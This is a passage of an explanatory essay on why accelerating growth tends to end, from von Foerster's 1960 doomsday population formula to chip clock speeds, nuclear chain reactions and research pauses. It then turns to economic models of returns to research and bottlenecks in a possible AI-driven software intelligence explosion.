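| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

These totals don't show when the acceleration ended. Real growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula's growth rate was lower then but kept rising, and it passed the real rate around 1975. By that time the real population was about 13% ahead of the formula, and it didn't fall below it until the mid-1990s. In 1987 *Science* published a follow-up, listed on Umpleby's website, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". ČT24's *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026) dates the slowdown to 1993, which is close to when the total fell below the formula but thirty years after growth began to slow.

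In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. Instead, the real population pulled further ahead of the hyperbolic formula over the next decade. In an October 2026 essay for *Science*, the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula had consistently done better than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s (quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026).

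It is less clear how much of history the hyperbola describes. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date when the formula's population becomes infinite to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also found that the formula, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Early growth was exponential and very slow, at about 0.03% a year. It gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700, following a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. If that is right, hyperbolic growth lasted about 260 years, and the population grew only about fivefold in that time.

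### Fewer births

The population could not have followed the hyperbola until 2026 in any case. If 50 babies were born each year for every 1,000 people, a birth rate that few countries have ever exceeded, and nobody died, the population would grow by 5% a year. The formula gives faster growth than that from 2007, when the population would be 9.3 billion. Critics of the paper also pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This minimum generation time is a very loose limit, because the formula doesn't break it until 2025, when the population would be 120 billion.

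Actual population growth slowed long before it reached either limit, and a lack of food was not the cause. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that technology would keep feeding everyone, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They were broadly right about food, and Popular Science credits the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields in the later twentieth century.

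The mistake concerned births and deaths. The demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that earlier growth had come from keeping more children alive, through sanitation, better nutrition and an understanding of germs. Families had not become much larger. His colleague Dalkhat Ediev says the same in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, and adds that growth could not go on accelerating once child mortality was low. For example, if women have six children each and survival improves from 50% to 95%, the average number who grow up rises from 3 to 5.7, but raising survival to 100% brings it only to 6.

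Then parents began to have fewer children. Contraception became easier to get, more women had an education and a job, and families moved to cities, where children cost more and contribute less work than on a farm. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children.

Von Foerster and colleagues had asked for this outcome. They proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. One method under discussion was to tax families with more than two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Some governments used force, as in China's one-child policy and India's sterilisation campaign of the 1970s, but Spears thinks births would probably have fallen anyway.

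But the population is still growing, because death rates have fallen too and the large generations born earlier have had children. In the UN projections that IBTimes UK cites, it peaks at roughly 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then falls slightly. That peak would be 3.4 times the 1960 population, so the population would have grown a good deal after the acceleration ended.

### The link that broke

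The feedback behind the hyperbola may nonetheless have been real. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, describes a mechanism for it. People have ideas, the ideas allow the land to feed more people, and the larger population has more ideas. If everyone is equally likely to think of something useful, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. If the population always expands to the size that technology can support, its growth rate is also proportional to its size, which gives p = 2.

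Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions should have had more inventors and pulled ahead. By 1500 the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This order fits the theory, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in many ways besides size.

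In Kremer's model, population growth stops accelerating because people with high enough incomes respond to further gains by having fewer children. Technology keeps improving, but it raises incomes instead of population, which breaks the feedback loop between technology and population. Population figures from before 1960 showed little sign of this because most of the world was not yet rich enough for the effect to dominate.

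In *1960*, Alexander (2019) calls this slowdown the cancellation of the singularity. After the Industrial Revolution, machines made up for some of the missing people, but they did not do research, so the number of researchers still depended on births. Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

Birchenall thinks von Foerster got the mathematics right but mistook temporary demographic conditions for a timeless law. An observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall is similarly cautious about AI, where he thinks current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

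He also warns against extending the present fall in births. As a deliberately silly forecast, he applied Japan's natural loss of 0.77% a year to the whole world and arrived at an empty planet on 5 May 3108. (A constant loss of 0.77% would in fact leave about two million people alive on that day.)

Alexander and Birchenall could both be right. AI researchers might restore the broken link, but the restored loop would still depend on conditions that may not last, such as the supply of chips and investors' willingness to pay for them.

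### Epidemics, animals, bombs and chips

An epidemic slows as fewer people remain who can catch the disease. Suppose each patient at first infects two others. Once half the population is immune, half of those infections no longer happen, so each patient infects only one other person and the number of cases stops growing. But many people are still ill then, and they keep infecting others as the epidemic declines. In the simplest model, in which people mix at random and don't change their behaviour, about 80% have caught the disease by the end. The figure is 94% if each patient at first infects three others, and 58% if each infects one and a half on average. Some people always escape infection, even though only the shortage of susceptible people stops the epidemic.

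The Danish doctor Peter Panum studied a real case of this kind. Measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, after an absence of 65 years, and within months about 6,000 of the 7,782 inhabitants fell ill. Some who escaped were old people already immune from the previous outbreak. Others lived in villages that had cut themselves off, so the epidemic ended partly because people decided to stop it.

Animals stop growing for a different reason, according to a model that Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist published in 2001 as *A General Model for Ontogenetic Growth*. An animal of mass m can supply its cells with energy in proportion to m^¾, but keeping those cells alive costs energy in proportion to m. Only the surplus is available for growth:

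dm/dt = a m^¾ − b m

If an animal's mass doubles, its energy supply rises by 68% and its upkeep by 100%, so the surplus available for growth eventually disappears. The animal gains the most mass per day when it is at 32% of its final mass. Biologists dispute whether energy supply scales with mass to exactly the ¾ power, but the result is similar for any exponent below 1.

The final mass in this model is (a/b)⁴, so it is very sensitive to b, which sets the energy needed for upkeep. Halving b makes the adult animal 16 times as heavy. But when an animal has only a ten-thousandth of its final mass, upkeep takes just a tenth of its energy, and halving b at that stage speeds up growth by only about 6%. Someone who measured the young animal's growth could easily fail to tell whether it would reach 50 kilograms or 800.

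The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb ends because it blows its own fuel apart. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out and can split other nuclei about a hundred-millionth of a second later. If the number of splits doubles each time, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 doublings, or less than a millionth of a second. The energy released makes the metal expand, so more neutrons escape through the gaps between nuclei. The reaction dies out once each split causes less than one further split on average. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city even though its reaction stopped after splitting less than one of its 64 kilograms of uranium, under 2% of what the fuel supply would have allowed.

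Computer chips are a slower example. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take in sequence each second. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, took about 740,000 steps a second. The company's fastest chips reached about 60 million in 1993 and 3.8 billion in late 2004, so their speed doubled about every two years between those dates. Over the next twenty years, the record for desktop chips rose to only 6.2 billion, whereas growth at the earlier pace would have taken it past 3 trillion.

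The obstacle was heat. Smaller transistors could run on lower voltages, so engineers had been able to make each generation of chips switch faster without making it hotter. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because too much current would have leaked through transistors that were switched off. Faster clocks then produced more heat than an ordinary computer can get rid of. This limit is practical, and enthusiasts who cool their chips with liquid helium have passed 9 billion steps a second, but the trend ended because almost nobody would pay for such a computer.

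### New technologies for old

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors on each chip, so total computing power kept rising after clock speeds levelled off. Ray Kurzweil expects this kind of succession to happen repeatedly.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil listed five technologies used for computing since about 1900: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that each follows an S-curve, and that as one approaches its limit, the pressure to find a replacement grows and the next technology starts its own S-curve. By his figures, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He concluded that growth would continue after silicon chips reached their limit, as it had after vacuum tubes reached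 theirs.

The physicist Theodore Modis replied in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that a series of S-curves can form a larger S-curve. The early part of the larger curve also looks exponential, so the fact that new S-curves have replaced old ones so far does not show that another will always follow.

Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether later technologies add as much as earlier ones. Suppose a new technology arrives every ten years and each multiplies computing power by ten. Growth is then exponential for as long as the replacements keep coming. Now suppose the first technology adds one order of magnitude, the second adds 0.8, the third adds 0.64, and so on. Computing power then approaches a limit of 100,000 times its starting level, as Modis would predict. After three technologies, it has multiplied by 1,000 in Kurzweil's version and by about 275 in Modis's. Historians of computing could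 easily attribute that gap, which is less than fourfold after thirty years, to one disappointing technology, so neither man can settle the matter from a list of five. Modis must be right eventually, since a finite world can't contain an endless series of larger limits, but his argument doesn't show how many technologies are still to come.

Several processors on a chip help only with work that can be split into parts and done at the same time. Training an AI model is mostly work of this kind and has benefited greatly. A calculation in which every step depends on the previous one has gained far less since 2005. So a new technology did take over if we measure total computing power, but hardly at all if we measure how fast a computer can carry out a fixed sequence of steps.

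### Halts by decision

People sometimes stop a process that could have continued. The power of the largest nuclear explosion rose by a factor of about 2,500 in sixteen years, from about 20 kilotons of TNT in 1945 to about 50 megatons in October 1961, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb later known as the Tsar Bomba. The bomb could have produced 100 megatons, but its designers replaced some of the uranium with lead to reduce the radioactive fallout.

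Nobody has set off a larger bomb since. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where explosions of that size are impractical. The treaty was easier to keep because missiles were becoming more accurate, so military planners preferred several smaller warheads to one enormous bomb. Tests in the atmosphere were also easy to detect from abroad, so neither side had to trust the other very much. It is hard to say whether the treaty would have held if a bigger bomb had offered a decisive advantage.

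A halt in genetics was much shorter. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be dangerous. Researchers complied, although no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions that would let most of the work resume. The US government issued detailed guidelines in 1976. In 1982 it approved the first medicine made with the new methods, human insulin from bacteria.

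The pause in genetic engineering barely shows in the field's growth over the following decades. It delayed some experiments by a year or two and changed how biologists carried them out, but they still had the same methods and the same reasons to use them. The limit on bomb size has lasted more than sixty years, probably because the reasons for building larger bombs weakened at the same time. A deliberate halt seems more likely to become a plateau when the people who chose it no longer have much to gain by continuing. If the gains keep rising, as they would in an intelligence explosion, the pressure to resume grows.

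### Why endings are common

These processes have little in common except that each depended on several conditions. The chain reaction needed fuel, a supply of neutrons and a core that held together. Faster clock speeds needed smaller transistors, lower voltages and customers. An explosion ends when any one of its necessary conditions fails.

Growth can be very unlikely to continue for long even when each condition it depends on looks safe on its own. Suppose that there are ten conditions, and that each has a 95% chance of surviving the next doubling. The chance that all ten survive is about 60% for one doubling, but only 0.6% for ten doublings in a row, which would be a thousandfold increase.

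The calculation probably overstates the danger to growth when people are trying to sustain it. It assumes that a failed condition can't be replaced and that the conditions fail independently. When chipmakers could no longer lower voltages, they found another way to increase computing power. Companies with much to gain from better AI would look for similar substitutes, perhaps with help from the AI itself. Some conditions are also necessary only for acceleration, not for growth. World population lost one of these in the 1960s and has still not leveled off more than sixty years later.

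Using past cases as evidence has another problem. Every accelerating process that anyone has watched to its end has ended by definition, and in a finite world all the others will end too. More examples would not make this more certain, and we would learn little from them about when the next process will stop.

Acceleration ended in all of these cases, but total growth varied widely. World population will have doubled between three and four times from 1800 to its expected peak. The largest nuclear explosion doubled in power about 11 times, and clock speeds doubled about 12 times between 1971 and 2004. The chain reaction in a bomb doubles about 80 times. Total growth therefore ranges from a factor of ten to a factor of about a trillion trillion. If all we know about machine intelligence is that its acceleration will end, it could end almost anywhere in that range. To narrow the range, we need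 to know how much AI research yields as it gets harder, and which of its inputs might run out.

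## Diminishing returns to research

Researchers usually solve the easier problems first. The remaining problems need more people, more time or more expensive equipment, so the same effort achieves less. Some advances, such as new instruments, make later experiments easier. AI systems that took over AI research would face both effects. Their progress would speed up only if each improvement gave them enough extra research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty.

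In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), β measures the net result of the two effects. If β is zero, a research team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is ½, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time A quadruples, although the team still adds more to A each year than it did the year before. If β is 2, even the amount it adds each year shrinks, halving each time A doubles. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is ½, doubling the pace of research takes four times as many researchers.

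### When AI research would accelerate

For A to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the number of researchers therefore supports λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

If research effort grows by a constant percentage each year, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort. So r is also the number of times capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

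If AI systems do the research with a fixed amount of computing power, each doubling of their efficiency A doubles the research labour, which supports r further doublings of A. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β gives the same threshold, because it is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Ord uses r for the growth exponent p, while most estimates for AI software use it for the returns to research, λ/β. The threshold is 1 for both, but away from it they are equal only if β is 1. With λ = ½, returns to research of 2 correspond to a growth exponent of only 1.25, and the exponent stays below 1.5 however high the returns are.

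If λ = ½ and β = 1, which is below the threshold, r and p are both ½ and A grows roughly as the square of time. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. If growth starts at 10% a year, the first doubling takes a little over 8 years, the second about 12 and the tenth about 187. Under a power law, progress becomes very slow but never stops.

A loop below the threshold can still amplify growth that comes from elsewhere. If companies keep adding computing power at a steady rate, A in Jones's equation settles into exponential growth, doubling r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of computing power. That is once if r is ½ and nine times if r is 0.9. Growth would start to slow as soon as companies stopped adding chips, though until then the loop might look self-sustaining.

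### How much harder ideas have become

Charles Jones later measured how quickly research gets harder, with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For each field they compared the growth of some output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, with the growth of research effort. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers.

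The best-known result from Bloom and his colleagues concerns Moore's law. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of transistors about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without speeding up productivity growth, and growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

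Over those four decades, the density of chips doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times, so r for chips was about 5. Ideas were getting much harder to find, but r was still above 1, so progress in chips would have accelerated if computers had been able to do the chip designers' work. For the US economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an r of only about a third.

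The main difficulty with the method is deciding which research to count. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that Bloom and his colleagues examined many fields but reported only a few, because they often could not match the research to the result. Electric light, for example, became cheaper because generators improved as well as bulbs, and nobody knew how to add up all the relevant research. The selection may therefore favour fields where a recognisable group of researchers pursued a single measurable goal.

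When a field expands quickly, newcomers may be less productive than existing researchers. Dividing spending by an average wage then overstates the growth of research effort, which makes estimates of r too low. For whole economies, research output is also uncertain. Economists infer productivity from the growth that labour and capital don't explain, and the result depends on their assumptions about education, wages and real GDP.

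### Estimates for AI software

Chess programs offer unusually good data because anyone can run an old and a new version on the same computer. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013, and measured how much less computation it needed over time to play equally well. They estimated r at about 0.8, which is below the threshold.

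The estimate of r depends on who counts as a chess researcher, which could mean only the people working on Stockfish or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group tends to grow faster, so counting only that group lowers the estimate. Progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added neural networks. More generally, Erdil and colleagues found that measures of research effort often explained progress no better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

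For AI itself, the most detailed case for a high r comes from Forethought, a research organisation. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They rely mainly on an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the efficiency of training image-recognition programs doubled about 1.4 times each time research effort doubled. They then adjust this figure, for example upwards for discoveries that make a model more capable instead of cheaper, and downwards because past progress may have relied on growing amounts of computing power.

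The follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is ½, each doubling takes 68% longer than the last when r is 0.4, 6% less time when r is 1.2, and 22% less time when r is 3.6. At the central value, efficiency rises about four-thousandfold, or twelve doublings, in the time it takes for the doubling time to halve. An r slightly above 1 therefore produces a fairly gradual acceleration.

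Both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same Epoch estimates, so they do not confirm each other. The data also come from years when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress came from the researchers. That share matters because AI labour would replace only the researchers.

### What a point of capability is worth

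The most recent estimate comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they examine whether each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to produce the next improvement of the same size, with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant. They do not assume that AI already does all the research.

The first estimate of r comes from growth rates. Each year, the algorithms used to train AI have become about three times as efficient, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. If these trends are steady, r is about 1.

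They then measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI tests into one score. Each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration if those 4.5 points more than double research productivity, a gain of more than about 15% per point.

They estimate how much each point has been worth by comparing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made software engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If both are right, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which was too little for the loop to sustain itself. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

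However, this result depends heavily on the figure for training efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates, some of which cover only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training a model. The table shows the result for each estimate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research, r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
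|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point is enough for acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold estimate very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth about 4%, which is too little for acceleration in every row. Even if the engineers correctly estimated how much faster they work, that figure would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also needs inputs other than labour.

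The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the recent points have been worth more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 17%, which is above their threshold.

Their estimate of r has a similar weakness, because it assumes that effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for some time. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has jumped, efficiency may not have caught up yet, and comparing their growth rates now would make r look too low. The AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on AI labour.

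### Loops that support each other

Besides improving its software, AI may increase its own research labour by designing better chips or earning money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, together with an economy that finances them. In this model, growth becomes super-exponential if the feedback loops combined are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

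AI research labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software multiplied by the power of the chips. If AI does the research in both fields, then under Jones's equation progress accelerates when their two values of r add up to more than 1. For example, if software and chips each had an r of 0.6, progress in either would slow down if it improved alone, but progress in both would accelerate if they improved together.

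In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all the software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and growth reaches infinity within six years. As with Kendiukhov's model, we can't infer from the date how high capability would go.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The high r for chips helps to explain these odds. But the loops with better odds are slower, since a new chip factory takes years to build. Weak returns to software research would therefore not rule out acceleration, though they might delay it considerably.

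### Researchers who can improve their own minds

The estimates of r all come from research by people whose brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that this makes human history a poor guide. An AI could use its discoveries to give itself more computing power, faster processing or better methods of thinking, then use the improved mind to discover more. He calls the gain from this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and describes three possible outcomes.

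In the case he calls a fizzle, an AI's performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put into it. If the original work was 1,000 units, performance is 6.908. Adding that to the original work and recalculating raises performance to only 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. This plateau depends on counting the original work only once, and diminishing returns alone would not produce it. If the AI keeps working year after year, the total work keeps growing and performance keeps rising, although extremely slowly.

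Yudkowsky's second case is a gradual rise in economic growth. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for a long time. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, a single AI contributes only a small part of all research, and machines speed up the economy as they become cheaper and more numerous.

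Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue for the third case, an explosion. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not, so he concludes that large gains in intelligence need not require exponentially more effort. Later humans invented farming, science and computers without being able to redesign their brains, and he argues that an AI that could redesign itself should improve much faster.

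He admits that this short version is greatly oversimplified. Time is a poor measure of how much work natural selection did, which also depends on population size and how strongly conditions favoured intelligence. There is also no scale on which we can compare the two steps. Paul Christiano gave another answer in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology. Our ancestors may have made rapid technological progress because they had neglected easy improvements until then, whereas AI developers look for such improvements from the start.

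The estimates for software also address part of the argument, because people have been redesigning AI systems for decades and they too found the easier improvements first. An AI that redesigned itself would start with the harder ones that remained. But the estimates are weak evidence of what a much more intelligent researcher could find. Jones's model treats better AI as more research labour, so Ord calls its runaway case an efficiency explosion instead of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also use its research to become more intelligent whenever that would bring greater returns.

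### If returns fall along the way

The models usually hold r constant, but it could change. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double its efficiency. In a model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), AI agents quickly find the easy improvements and then find very few more.

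A spurt might also be limited to certain abilities. AI can improve code quickly because a computer can run each new version and measure the result. Judging whether a research direction is promising takes longer and is harder to automate. Efficiency gains could therefore accelerate for a time while the abilities that matter in most other work keep improving at their usual pace.

A falling r can turn an explosion into something very like a plateau. Suppose that λ = 1, r starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, and that β starts at ½ and rises by 0.05 with every doubling. The doublings get shorter at first, and the fastest takes less than two months. After ten doublings β and r have both reached 1, and from then on the doublings get longer. A rises about four-millionfold in the first eight years, through 22 doublings, but the next eight doublings take more than 120 years. The equation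 still has no growth limit, but people living through the later period would find it hard to distinguish from a plateau.

Davidson and Houlden allow for this kind of ending by including a limit on how far software can improve. They guess there is a 60% chance of a software explosion that fits more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. Their estimate drops to 20% for more than ten years of progress.

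A forecast can be badly wrong even if it starts from an accurate estimate of r. In the example with falling returns, someone who correctly measured r as 2 and assumed it would stay constant would predict infinite capability after about 3.4 years. A would actually have risen 128-fold by then.

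## Bottlenecks and finite supplies

Besides researchers, AI companies need chips for experiments, data to train on and time for each training run to finish. Even if AI systems could supply unlimited research labour, a shortage of any of these could hold progress back, depending on how well the extra labour could make up for it.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why extra processors often speed up a computer less than people expect. Part of almost every program has to run one step at a time, and extra processors don't help with that part.

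The same applies to any work that speeds up unevenly. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and a new AI tool does 90 days of the work instantly. The rest still takes 10 days, so the project is ten times as fast. A better tool can't make the project faster unless it takes over some of the remaining work.

In general, if a tool does a share a of the work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

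1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

| Speed of the tool | Does 50% of the work | Does 90% of the work | Does 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Instantaneous | 2 | 10 | 100 |

An AI that does 99% of the work ten times as fast speeds up the whole job exactly as much as one that does 90% of it a hundred times as fast. Once a tool is fast, extending it to more of the work helps much more than making it even faster.

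Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same mix of work as before, but researchers may change the mix. If simulations took no time, for example, a physicist might run a thousand of them instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The speed-up could then exceed tenfold, because simulations would have replaced some of the slower work.

### How well inputs replace each other

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, users raise the ratio of the first to the second by σ%. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, since nobody buys extra left shoes because they are cheap. Two brands of petrol have a very high σ.

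For two equally important inputs X and Z, a common formula for output is

R = (½X^q + ½Z^q)^(1/q), with q = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows output as X grows while Z stays at 1. For σ = 0 and σ = 1, it gives the values that the formula approaches.

| σ | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 10,000 | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
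| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

The fixed input caps output whenever σ is below 1, but the height of the cap depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of X only doubles output. At σ = 0.9, the cap is 512 times the starting level, and output is still far below it when X has grown ten-thousandfold. The degree of substitutability therefore matters, because a bottleneck that allows a 500-fold increase in research would be little reassurance to anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

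### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, the economy depends on many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. As the automated tasks become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the tasks that remain. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in Beethoven's day, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

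Rapid automation can therefore coexist with steady economic growth. Aghion and his colleagues found that growth could explode if machines took over every task, but that a few essential tasks only people can do would be enough to prevent it.

Charles Jones has since called such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that economic growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ between software and everything else were ½, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

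In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examined how automation has contributed to American growth. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. On this account, the main benefit of automation comes after a machine has taken over a task, because the machine then keeps improving faster than a worker would have.

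Jones accepts that AI will continue to improve very rapidly but still expects it to have only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

The size of the effect depends on how soon the remaining tasks can be automated. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's results that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. But in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Jones's scenarios differ this much even though all of them contain weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he thinks automation will come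 earlier.

An economy also includes a lot of physical work, such as building houses and caring for patients. AI researchers do nearly all of their work on computers, so AI might take over almost all of it long before it could do the same across the whole economy.

### Weak links in AI research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the model of Aghion and his colleagues to AI research. If AI can do a share α of the research tasks and L people do the rest, then even with unlimited AI labour, research cannot exceed

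L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With α = 0.9 and σ = 0, this gives Amdahl's tenfold limit, because all the researchers move to the tenth of the tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli's main calculation uses a σ of 0.61, a value from one of Epoch AI's models of automation, which raises the limit to about 370-fold. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. If the share that needs people falls from 10% to 5%, the limit doubles at σ = 0 and rises almost sixfold at σ = 0.61. So progress can keep accelerating even while some tasks still need people, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

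The number of chips available to run AI also limits research. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 9,000. Its research can grow at most tenfold, however many kinds of task the AI can do. If the AI learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. To get past this limit without buying chips, the company needs AI that does more work per chip.

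A software explosion therefore requires two kinds of progress, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of work that needs people is shrinking. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human work.

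At that pace, the human share shrinks about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency is rising only 1.07 times as fast as required, too small a margin to tell whether it is fast enough. Tadepalli then varied all the assumptions within the published ranges. Both kinds of progress were fast enough in 49% of the simulated cases, and in another 37% only efficiency rose too slowly. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

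The estimate for the human share probably overstates AI's abilities, because it measures a task's difficulty only by how long the task takes a person. Choosing a research direction might take an experienced scientist an hour, while writing a routine program takes a week, so the choice counts as the easier task. If AI remained poor at such decisions, they could become a bottleneck no matter how long its time horizon grew.

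### Can researchers replace computing power?

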